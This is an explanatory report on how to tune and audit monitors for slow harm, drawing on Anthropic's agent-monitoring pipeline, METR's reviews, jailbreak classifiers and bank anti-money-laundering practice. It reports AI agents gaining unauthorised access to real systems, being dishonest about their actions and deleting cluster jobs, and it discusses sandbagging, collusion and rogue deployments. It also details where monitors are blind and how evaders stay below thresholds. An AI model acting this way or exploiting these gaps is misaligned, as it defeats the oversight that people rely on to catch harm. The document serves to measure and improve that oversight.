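Anthropic has published more detail about what happens between a flag and human review. Its April update describes two monitors that examine most employees' use of agents after the fact. Both run on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one they were monitoring.

One monitor reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. It covers all output from the most common agent programs and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. The second also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier steps of the session. It covers 25% of the exchanges in which the common programs take an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, 0.02% of all traffic, and everything the first monitor flags.

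Sampling reduces recall only slightly in long sessions on the common programs. If the sampling is random, the second monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one action in a session of ten, and the prompt may reveal what came before. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of reading at least one exchange is only 18%, even in a session of 100.

Anthropic tested the second monitor on several sets of transcripts. The current version, unlike the earlier one, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

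| Test | Flagged by the earlier version | Flagged by the current version |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that staff wrote for an exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts with reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Synthetic transcripts with dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The real transcripts are the most informative, but catching five of the seven is compatible with a recall from about 36% to 92%. The current version missed one more of them than the earlier version, even though it flags about three times as much ordinary traffic. Anthropic also acknowledges that recall could be very low against certain strategies if a model knew of them.

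A second stage then discards 95% of this monitor's flags. A summarising tool picks out about 30 transcript summaries a week for a researcher, and staff read roughly 50 full records of agents' work a week. Anthropic doesn't publish its total traffic, but if the monitor read a million exchanges a week and flagged 1%, it would produce 10,000 flags, the second stage would leave 500, and the researcher would see 30 summaries.

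If the number of summaries stays near 30 while traffic grows, this stage effectively caps the number of alerts, and a person learns about a shrinking share of the exchanges.

To test the second stage, Anthropic hid the five transcripts from the exercise in a day's traffic, and four surfaced. With only five cases, the plausible range for recall is about 38% to 96%. Anthropic ran no such test on the flags from the other monitor. It also changes the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall. Like the exclusions in Sigma's rules, these filters remove common sources of false alarms, and they could accumulate in the same way.

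Some real incidents were lost at this stage. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on more catastrophic harm. Anthropic would have liked to see both. The pipeline did find several of the most important dangerous actions from the model's internal use, and some cases of dishonesty that nothing else had detected.

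Review capacity has also been a problem in training. Models learn from large collections of practice tasks, called environments, and a flawed one can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and reviewers mistakenly dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

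In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. U.S. Bank faced a similar backlog and limited its alerts. An organisation can also stay within its review budget by slowing the activity it monitors, as Anthropic did, at least when it controls that activity.

### METR's assessments of company monitoring

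These figures come from the companies themselves, and an outsider might reach different conclusions. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, has examined several companies with access to their unpublished information.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

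The conclusion suggests that monitoring in early 2026 was better protection against a large, lasting operation than against a small one. It doesn't include how much of each company's activity the monitors covered. The companies could withdraw at any time without public notice, and they decided which of their private information METR could release. METR left out some unflattering claims that it didn't consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

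METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions. But Anthropic's pre-release assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, which led METR to suspect that other cases remained undetected. METR also mostly agreed that diffuse sandbagging added little risk, but found significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning for that claim.

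METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against sudden, conspicuous failures, but weak evidence against slow harm, which may look the same as no harm for much longer than a few weeks.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the new rating. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its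 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Doubt about the methods makes a reassuring result less informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods never give a false warning. If the methods detect a high risk 90% of the time, a reassuring result lowers that estimate to about 1%. If they detect it only half the time, the estimate falls to about 5%.

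The October review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues offer expert judgement about the methods but don't report a measured recall.

METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In March, OpenAI had put its coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9%. The figures concern different traffic at different times, so they don't necessarily conflict.

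Coverage sets an upper limit on recall, as it did at TD Bank, whose software never examined some transactions. If 20% of harmful sessions take place where no monitor runs, a monitor that catches 80% of the rest has an overall recall of 64%, and changing its threshold can't raise that above 80%.

Anthropic has had gaps of this kind too. Before the summer of 2026, it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. In July it discovered three incidents in which models under evaluation had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer gap. The filters should have been running from May 2025, but for about eleven months they did not run on the contractors' chats.

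### User patience as a budget on public chatbots

A filter on a public chatbot usually acts without a human reviewer, so if it flags a harmless question as dangerous, the user gets a refusal. The false-alarm budget therefore depends on how many wrongful refusals customers will tolerate and how much computing the company will pay for.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that look for *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on the first version, reports that 86% of jailbreaks in automated tests succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23% more computing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents their successor, these refusals and the extra computing limited the first version's practical use.

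Anthropic reported no statistically significant increase in refusals with the first version switched on. There could still have been a real increase, because a difference of 0.38 percentage points is hard to detect in a modest sample, yet it amounts to 3,800 refusals per million exchanges. The successor refuses 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million. Someone who has 20 exchanges a day would be refused about once every 100 days on average, instead of once every 13.

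Both rates include requests that the filter was right to refuse, so the share of wrongful refusals is somewhat lower. Both are also averages across users. A biology student probably asks far more questions that resemble dangerous ones than someone planning a holiday does, and so is refused far more often.

The successor achieves its lower rate with two stages. A probe reads the model's internal state while it responds and flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. A classifier that uses more compute then examines only those exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because it escalates flagged exchanges instead of refusing them.

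Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 go to the second stage for a closer look and 500 end in refusal. The second stage clears more than 99% of the exchanges it receives, without the user noticing. The danger, as with language models that review security alerts, is that it will clear faint but real cases.

The second-stage classifier evaluates the user's message and the model's reply together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but required 50% more computing before Anthropic added the lightweight first stage. The prompt for Anthropic's second internal monitor includes the session's history. OpenAI's internal monitor reads the full session, including the agent's reasoning.

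Monitoring more of a session helps catch harm that builds up within it, but not harm that someone spreads across sessions or accounts, unless another part of the system links them. None of the published refusal and flag rates measures recall for harm spread out in this way. To catch it, a chatbot company would need something like a CuSum for each user or group of linked accounts, each with its own share of the false-alarm budget. The company would also have to keep and analyse people's conversations for longer, which would reduce their privacy and require more computing.

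### Why agents may be easier to monitor than people

An AI company can record everything an agent reads, writes and runs, whereas an employer sees only traces of what its employees do, such as logins and database queries. Anthropic logs all of its models' work during reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and most of it during evaluations. A company that keeps such records can search them again when it has a better monitor. This is very useful for detecting slow threats, because evidence too faint to flag at the time is still there when a pattern emerges.

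The agents' written reasoning may be even more useful. The employee who replaces 40 legitimate record views with 40 stolen ones leaves the daily count unchanged, but an agent that did the same might write down why it opened each record. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. He cites a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the agent.

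AI reviewers' attention also doesn't decline after 20 minutes of harmless material, and a company can run thousands of them at once. They still make mistakes, as the tests on security alerts showed. Monitoring real use can catch things that tests before release miss. In one exercise, Anthropic's monitoring detected a deliberately misaligned model that its auditors missed.

Anthropic adds an argument from repetition. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to cause harm and takes each with probability p, independently. The chance that it acts exactly once is np(1 − p)^(n−1). This is greatest when p = 1/n, and even then it approaches only 37% as n grows. So a model will more likely than not either never act or act at least twice, and a model that acts repeatedly gives the monitor several chances. (The formula printed in Anthropic's footnote leaves out a subtraction from 1, but its figure of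 63% for "never or at least twice" is correct.)

Repeated harmful actions give a monitor more chances to raise an alert, but how much this helps depends on its recall, the share of harmful actions it catches. If misses are independent, a monitor that catches 50% of harmful actions will almost certainly raise an alert within ten of them, while one that catches 0.1% has less than a 10% chance of doing so within 100. Misses are unlikely to be independent, however, when the same model takes the same kind of action each time. Anthropic accordingly limits its claim to conspicuous misconduct by agents and excludes sandbagging.

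Coordination could also expose a slow threat. Anthropic argues that if agents passed a complicated plan to hundreds of others over a few days, a person would probably come across it. But copies of one model may behave alike without exchanging messages, just as they all make the same spelling choices, so diffuse sandbagging would not require a plan.

### Few incidents and no known base rate

Axelsson could guess the number of intrusions in his hypothetical network, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often AI agents deliberately cause harm and conceal it. The rate may be zero. Without a base rate, a company can't calculate what share of its alerts should be real, or tell whether a month with no detected harm was free of harm or its monitors missed some.

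The closest thing to a base rate comes from the monitors themselves. Anthropic's pipeline found Mythos Preview being dishonest about its excessive actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs (one in 500,000). The monitor that reads such output flags 1.2% of it, so at most about one flag in 6,000 would concern this behaviour, and someone who read the flags in random order would rarely see a case. The true rate could be higher, because this figure counts only the cases the pipeline found.

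Confirmed incidents are also scarce. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, and the total had reached 19 by mid-October. These cases can show what a monitor should look for, but they are too few to measure recall for each kind of misbehaviour, and they include only behaviour that someone noticed.

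New models may fail in ways that existing tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed such failures, and OpenAI paused access to it. A longer task gives an agent more opportunities for unwanted actions and the monitor more chances to raise false alarms, so a threshold that suited short sessions may produce too many of them in long ones.

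The advantages of full records could shrink. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Rein warns that records help only if the agent can't tamper with them, and argues that companies should protect the systems that store and display them as security-critical infrastructure.

A monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it watches. Two monitors that each catch 80% of harmful sessions would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they missed the same sessions. Adding more monitors with the same weakness wouldn't help. Models from one developer learn from similar data by similar methods, so their weaknesses are likely to overlap somewhat even without collusion.

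Anthropic looked for signs that its models were covering for each other when they graded or monitored one another's work. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They picked a substantial minority of these at random or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. That makes frequent collusion unlikely in the settings they checked, but this much reading would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts.

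## How to audit what a threshold misses

A monitor's alerts cover only the activity it flagged. To find what it misses, someone has to examine activity that raised no alert, or plant test cases and count how many the monitor catches. These methods take different amounts of effort and find different kinds of misses, so an operator worried about slow threats needs more than one.

The operator should first check that every record reaches the monitor. According to HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, most of the banks examined regularly compared the records in their source systems with those in their monitors. A few had earlier mishandled important data while changing their core systems, a mistake that can leave long gaps in monitoring. The regulator also rebuilt the banks' rules from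 their written specifications and compared the output with the live alerts. It found that most rules worked as intended.

### Below-threshold testing

Below-threshold testing shows whether a slightly lower threshold would catch more harm. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a band of scores just below the threshold and list every case in it from a recent period.
2. Draw a random sample from the list.
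3. Mix the sample into the ordinary alerts, so that reviewers don't know which cases they are.
4. Count the cases that deserved an alert and calculate a 95% interval for their share.
5. If the share is higher than the organisation is willing to miss, lower the threshold and test the next band.

The confidence interval matters because the samples are usually small. In the consultant's samples from U.S. Bank, described by the U.S. Department of Justice, 26 of 68 cases below one set of limits and 21 of 97 below another had no reasonable explanation. The 95% intervals are about 28% to 50% for the first sample and 15% to 31% for the second. Even at 15%, investigators would find one such case in every six or seven reviews, so the limits were too strict even though the exact rate is uncertain.

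*Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, recommends that a bank decide in advance what share of missed cases it will accept. A threshold passes only if the top of the interval is below that share. Vis uses samples of 264 and assumes at least ten minutes per review, so one test takes at least 44 hours. On simulated data, the quickest way to find the right threshold was to test the middle of the range, discard the half that couldn't contain the answer, and repeat. With 20 possible thresholds, that takes at most five tests, or about 220 hours at ten minutes per review.

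The thesis's formula for recall also needs a correction. It takes the share of cases above the threshold that are suspicious and divides it by the sum of that share and the corresponding share below the threshold, which is right only if the two groups are the same size. For the million-event monitor with ten harmful events a day, about 6% of the 106 alerts are harmful, compared with 0.0004% of the other 999,894 events. The formula gives a recall of 99.99%, but the monitor catches only 61% of the harmful events. An auditor has to multiply each share by the number of events in its group before applying the formula.

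Below-threshold testing can't find harm that scores far below the threshold. Suppose the auditor tests events from the band between 3.54 and 3.72 on the million-event monitor, which holds 100 or so events a day. If the only harmful events are the ten with a shift of four, a sample of 264 from this band will contain about two of them. Now add 200 harmful events a day with a shift of one. More than 99% of these score below the band, so the monitor misses about 203 harmful events a day instead of four. The expected number in the sample rises only from two to three, a difference that could easily be chance.

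A different test can show whether people are deliberately staying just under the threshold. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) plot how many transactions a bank handles at each size and fit a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the threshold. If there are more transactions than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above it, customers may be splitting payments to avoid an alert.

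In simulations by Jensen and colleagues, the test detected splitting when it affected 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it worked with 250,000 transactions but not with 50,000, and only if the auditor made a suitable guess about the largest payments that people were splitting. On real data from the Danish bank Spar Nord, they found no sign that anyone had learned the bank's secret thresholds. That is mildly reassuring about leaks, but the test would miss a patient launderer who stays far below the threshold, because those payments create no pile-up.

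Most of the banks in the HKMA review had a policy of reviewing their monitors at set intervals, ranging from 12 to 24 months. Some also required a review after a surge in alerts, a new product or a new laundering method. American regulators leave more to each bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, describes comparing a model's output with real outcomes as part of sound practice. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, but Bank Director reports that most money-laundering monitors would still count as models.

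### Random checks and the rule of three

An auditor can look for low-scoring harm by randomly sampling the cases the monitor didn't flag. Harm is usually so rare that the sample contains none. The *rule of three* then gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible.

Suppose a share p of the unflagged events is harmful. The chance that n random checks find no harm is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any larger share would probably have shown up in the sample:

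(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

If reviewers check 3,000 of a million daily events and find no harm, the harmful share could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 1,000 events a day. The table assumes five minutes per check.

| Random checks, none harmful | Harmful events a day that could remain | Review time |
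|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 | 25,000 hours |

The checks can be spread over many days. A team that makes ten a day for a year and finds no harm can put the limit at about 820 harmful events a day, averaged over the year. If one of 3,000 checks finds harm, the best estimate is 333 harmful events a day and the limit rises to about 1,600.

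Random checks are good at revealing widespread harm that the monitor scores as normal, but they are impractical for finding harm as rare as ten events in a million.

### Reviewing whole histories

Slow harm is easier to detect in a long sample of an employee's work than in a single day. If an employee who normally views 200 records a day steals 40 more, a reviewer who looks at one day sees 240 views, which is unremarkable. Over a year, even 12 stolen records a day raise the employee's total by nearly six standard deviations. The reviewer can also check whether the extra records belonged to customers the employee never served.

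An auditor can therefore draw employees, accounts or AI agents at random and review everything each one did over a long period. If 300 randomly chosen employees' histories contain no theft, the rule of three puts the number of thieves at no more than about 1% of staff, or 100 people at the firm with 10,000 employees. Reviewing those histories would take 600 hours at two hours each.

Software can score the histories first, but a simple average may hide a few suspicious transactions among hundreds of ordinary ones. *TRACK* (2026), which tests ways to score bank accounts for money laundering, reports this problem and finds that average-based scores can change substantially when a full history replaces a short one. Methods that put more weight on selected transactions kept false alerts low even as the researchers added ordinary activity. However, a slow theft may contain no single transaction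 that reveals it, so an operator would also want a running total.

Auditors often sample risky groups more heavily, which finds more cases per review but distorts the estimated overall rate unless they correct for it. Suppose 500 of the firm's 10,000 employees handle its most valuable records. The auditor reviews 100 of those employees and finds four thieves, then reviews 100 of the other 9,500 and finds one.

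| Group | Employees | Reviewed | Thieves found | Employees each review represents | Estimated thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable records | 500 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 95 | 95 |

The weighted estimate is 115 thieves. Without weights, the estimate from five thieves in 200 reviews would be 250. The weighted estimate is still very uncertain because most of it comes from one case. The 95% interval for the larger group alone runs from about 17 thieves to more than 500.

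When drawing the sample, the auditor has to give every group some chance of selection and record that chance. If the firm had reviewed only the 500 high-risk employees, it would have learned nothing about the other 9,500. The same method works with score bands, so an auditor can check many cases near the threshold and a few from every lower band.

### Planted test attacks

Sampling depends on reviewers to recognise harm. When testers plant attacks, they already know which cases are harmful, so they can measure how often the monitor raises an alert and how often a reviewer then acts on it.

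Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, took the idea from LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. Nobody knows when a real wave will arrive, so LIGO's scientists test their equipment with artificial signals. The version for security teams has four parts:

1. A library stores recordings of network traffic from different stages of attacks.
2. Software joins several recordings into a complete attack and changes the addresses to match the organisation's network.
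3. The software plays the attack into live or recorded traffic at a time the analysts don't know.
4. The software compares the analysts' reports with the known details.

The researchers tried this on 124 students, who worked in 63 groups and had 50 minutes to find two attacks in a university's recorded traffic. About half the groups had the detection software's default rules. For the rest, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules (14% of the active ones) that flagged things the university didn't care about, such as chat programs. Neither attack triggered any of the disabled rules.

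One attack raised a single high-priority alert. Only nine of the 32 groups with the default rules reported it, compared with 17 of the 31 groups with fewer distractions. The other attack raised several alerts, and 10 groups with the default rules and 12 with fewer distractions reported it, a difference that could be due to chance. The monitor raised alerts for both attacks in every group, so most of the misses came from the people reading the alerts. Experienced analysts might do better than these students, but the students knew that at least one attack was coming and could earn extra marks for finding an attacker.

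Rosso and colleagues tested only attacks that fit into a single session. Their software can change the timing and speed of each recording, so a tester could stretch an attack over a longer period. To test for slow theft, a firm could have a trusted employee open 40 unneeded records a day for six months, with only a few people aware of the exercise. Anthropic also ran a brief planted exercise, using five hidden transcripts.

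Planted attacks measure recall only for the kinds of attack testers thought of. They also need many repetitions, because a team that catches all of 30 planted attacks could still be missing up to 10% of similar ones. Each test uses part of the review budget, and someone has to be ready to stop the analysts before they shut down a server or accuse a trusted employee.

### Detection maps

Planting hundreds of slow thefts would take years. A firm can get some of the same information from a *detection map*, which gives the probability of an alert for each combination of step size and duration at the current threshold. To make one, an auditor can:

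1. Take real employee histories that earlier reviews found harmless.
2. Add a simulated theft of a given size and duration to copies of them.
3. Run the copies through the current monitor, with all its exclusions and caps.
4. Record the share that set off an alert, and repeat for other sizes and durations.

This takes computer time instead of reviewers' time, so the auditor can run 1,000 copies for each combination, enough to estimate each probability to within about three percentage points. Real histories also include holidays, busy seasons and other patterns that a formula would leave out.

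The map in the table comes from a formula instead and covers the monitor that judges each day separately, with a threshold of 3.72.

| Extra records a day | 1 day | 30 days | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (innocent) | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 5% | 24% |
| 12 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 11% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 9% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 80 | 4% | 73% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
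| 160 | 61% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If the firm wants at least a 50% chance of an alert, every combination below 50% is in the blind region. The most harmful one in the table is 12 records a day for five years, which adds up to 21,900 stolen records.

The row for innocent employees is there because anyone monitored for long enough will set off a false alarm. Over five years, a thief who takes four records a day has a 24% chance of setting off an alert, but an innocent employee has a 17% chance, so an alert would do very little to help a reviewer tell them apart.

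A detection map covers only the kinds of theft simulated to build it. An employee who replaces 40 legitimate record views with 40 stolen ones would not appear on this map. The map also goes out of date whenever someone changes the threshold, adds an exclusion or changes employees' work.

### The worst undetected damage

Managers who set a budget need a simpler figure, the most harm someone could do undetected at each level of false alarms. Researchers working on industrial control systems proposed plotting this as a curve in 2016. They argued that recall is useless against an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays below it, because recall is then zero at every threshold. A lower threshold still helps, since the attacker must do less harm to stay below it.

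Their curve plots the greatest undetected harm per unit of time against the mean time between false alarms. For each threshold, the auditor runs the monitor on harmless data and divides the running time by the number of false alarms. The auditor then works out the most harmful attack that never crosses that threshold. A better detector has a lower curve because it allows less undetected harm at the same false-alarm rate.

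The researchers tested this on a small water-treatment plant built for experiments, where an attacker made a tank overflow by falsifying its level sensor. A detector that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so low that false alarms were frequent. A CuSum prevented an overflow with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval comes from only eight hours of operation without an attack, or about three false alarms, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The researchers recommend counting false alarms with real operating data but measuring harm in simulations, because testing attacks on a working plant could flood it.

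Estimating false alarms with a formula would be riskier, because real noise may not follow a bell curve. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) proposes thresholds that keep the rate within the budget for a wide range of noise, but they let larger attacks go undetected. In the simplest case, guaranteeing at most one false alarm in 10,000 from the mean and standard deviation alone requires a threshold of about 100 standard deviations, compared with 3.72 for a bell curve, and almost any attack would stay below 100.

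The 2016 curve may also understate the danger, because it considers only attackers who never set off an alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also examines "hidden" attacks, which set off alarms exactly as often as normal operation does. Operators who expect one false alarm a day, and still get one, may notice nothing.

An employer could draw a similar curve using the average amount stolen before the first alert. The table gives the values for the firm with 10,000 employees, assuming a well-tuned CuSum, a thief who picks the most damaging pace, and a cost of $100 per review.

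| False alarms a day | Mean time between false alarms, per employee | Records stolen at the worst pace | Annual cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every four days | 40,000 days | 6,200 | $9,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 days | 3,100 | $37,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 days | 1,500 | $146,000 |

Managers can use these figures to compare the costs of different false-alarm budgets. Suppose each stolen record costs the firm $50. Going from one false alarm a day to four costs about $110,000 more a year and cuts the loss from each thief by about $77,000, so it pays if the firm expects at least three new thieves every two years. Going down to one every four days saves about $27,000 a year but adds $154,000 to the loss from each thief. That makes sense only if the firm expects fewer than one new thief every five or six years.

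Few firms know how many thieves to expect, but they can check whether the number their current false-alarm budget implies is believable. These figures somewhat overstate the value of extra reviews, because most thieves won't choose the worst pace.

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes a similar trade-off between the cost of false alarms and the damage an attacker does before detection, and lets the expected damage vary over time. A plant could then lower its threshold when a successful attack would do the most harm.

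### Look-backs and expiring exclusions

After lowering a threshold, an operator can run the new setting over old records to identify specific people to investigate and measure how much the old setting missed. The operator can also see how much the old threshold delayed detection by comparing when each case would first have set off an alert under the new threshold with when someone found it.

A six-month look-back, like U.S. Bank's, can miss harm from earlier years. An operator that can't search several years of records in full could search a random sample of months from the whole period and scale up the results. For slow threats, it should instead choose accounts at random and search each one's complete history, because six months of a five-year theft may look normal.

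A look-back can find only what the new threshold would catch, and only in records the organisation has kept.

Exclusions need a different check because they suppress alerts at any threshold. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that Sigma's rules include no condition for reconsidering an exclusion, and that no one is responsible for removing one.

An expiry date makes someone responsible for reviewing each exclusion. When analysts add an exclusion, they can record the reason, the owner and a date after which it lapses unless the owner renews it. The monitor can keep a log of the alerts the exclusion suppresses, and the owner checks a random sample of them before renewing it. If 60 checks find no harm, up to 5% of the suppressed alerts could still be harmful.

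A company can start with the exclusions that an attacker could satisfy most easily, particularly those that exclude a broad range of activity, as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest. Among Sigma exclusions based on a file's location or name, they found that a program with no special privileges could satisfy 64% by using the right filename. Another 33% would require privileges that an ordinary program lacks. They also cite an experiment in which Uetz and other researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a live company network.

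Reviewing every exclusion once a year is feasible. Sigma had 1,381 exclusions in force, and at 15 minutes each, a company with that many would spend about 345 hours a year on reviews, or about a fifth of one person's time. Letting an exclusion lapse by accident creates more work than reviewing it, because the false alarms return all at once.

### Estimating missed cases from overlap

Organisations also learn about harm from tips, customer complaints and audits. If these sources find cases independently of the monitor, the overlap between their cases and the monitor's can be used to estimate how many cases both missed.

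Suppose the monitor finds 40 thefts in a year, audits find 20, and ten thefts appear on both lists. The monitor found half of the audited cases, so its recall is about 50%. If it found 40 thefts with a recall of 50%, there were about 80 in total. The two lists together contain 50, which leaves about 30 that nobody found. In general:

estimated total = (cases found by the monitor × cases found by audits) / cases found by both

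With so few cases, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 30% to 70%, which corresponds to a total of 57 to 134 thefts.

The formula assumes that every confirmed case is real, that staff can tell when two reports concern the same case, and that both methods cover the same people over the same period. It also assumes that a case found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

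If both methods find the same conspicuous cases, the estimate of missed cases will be too low. Suppose that, of the AI company's 100 incidents, the monitor flags 28 and employees report ten of those 28. The formula gives a total of 28 × 10 / 10 = 28, which implies that the monitor missed nothing, when it missed 72. If quick alerts stop thefts before colleagues can notice them, few cases will appear on both lists, and the estimate of missed cases will be too high.

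Random audits are a better second method than tips because they don't favour conspicuous cases. They can still share a weakness with the monitor if both rely on the same incomplete records. Grouping similar cases and estimating each group separately also helps if each group has enough cases.

Some harms produce few independent reports. A customer may notice a false charge on a credit card, but *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out that money laundering has no direct victim and may therefore go undetected for longer. A bank that compares its laundering alerts with customer complaints will find very little overlap.

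### Dividing the budget

These tests are useful only if the operator has some capacity left to act on the results, which U.S. Bank did not.

Reserving a little review time for random checks lowers recall only slightly. If the million-event monitor's reviewers use the time for ten of their 100 daily false alarms on random checks, the threshold rises from 3.72 to about 3.75, and recall for events with a shift of four falls by one percentage point. This frees about 300 hours a year, enough to review 150 randomly chosen whole histories at two hours each. If all 150 are harmless, at most about 2% of the people or accounts are causing harm that a reviewer could recognise.

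The reserve should grow with the number of automatic decisions. One bank in the HKMA review used machine learning to dismiss low-risk alerts, and staff checked a sample of the dismissals. The bank tracked the share of alerts the software wrongly dismissed. Any organisation that lets a language model dismiss alerts needs a similar check.

Part of the false-alarm budget should also go to checks over long time windows. The table shows what would happen if the firm with 10,000 employees kept its budget of one false alarm a day but used half of it for a yearly check of each employee's total.

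| Theft | Chance of an alert, daily checks only | Chance of an alert, half daily and half yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 160 records in one day | 61% | 56% |
| 40 records a day for 30 days | 9% | 34% |
| 12 records a day for a year | 11% | Over 99% |
| 4 records a day for a year | 5% | 44% |

The firm detects sudden thefts at a rate five percentage points lower but becomes much better at detecting slow ones. It could stagger the yearly checks so that reviewers don't receive more than 180 false alarms at once. The improvement depends on stable baselines, so real results would be worse. A thief could also do harm for many months before the yearly check.

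An operator can also set different thresholds according to how much harm each person could do. Banks in Hong Kong use stricter thresholds for high-risk customers. At the firm, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 employees handle especially sensitive records, and the firm allows half its false alarms to come from that group. The average time to detect someone stealing 80 records a day falls from 23 days to 10 in that group and rises from 23 to 32 among everyone else. This is worthwhile if a sensitive record is several times as valuable as an ordinary one. Innocent employees in the sensitive group would each face five times as many false alarms as before.

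*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests randomly varying the mean time between false alarms from one period to the next. This may catch an attacker who has learned the usual threshold and stays just below it. A varying threshold does slightly worse than a constant one against an attacker who doesn't adapt. If the million-event monitor raised 50 false alarms on nine days out of ten and 550 on the tenth, it would still average 100 a day, but recall for events with a shift of two would fall from 4.3% to 3.7%.

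If no threshold within the false-alarm budget makes the blind region small enough, the firm can limit what people do without review. For example, it could require a manager's approval after every 1,000 records an employee opens for customers they don't serve. A thief working at any pace could then steal at most 1,000 records between reviews, compared with about 3,100 for a thief working at the worst pace against a well-tuned CuSum. The limit also works when the theft looks completely normal.

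Such limits make honest employees wait for approval, and managers who approve dozens of requests a week may stop reading them. The firm also has to combine the totals of employees who work together, or several thieves could each stay within the limit.

### Privacy and reviewers who miss harm

When a random check finds nothing, someone has examined an innocent person's activity. A year of whole-history reviews could expose employees' illnesses, customers' spending or users' private conversations with a chatbot. Keeping records for longer also leaves more for an intruder to steal. An operator can hide names until a reviewer finds something suspicious, restrict who sees the records, and delete them after the longest time window has passed. Hiding names makes some patterns harder to judge, because the reviewer may need to know a person's job.

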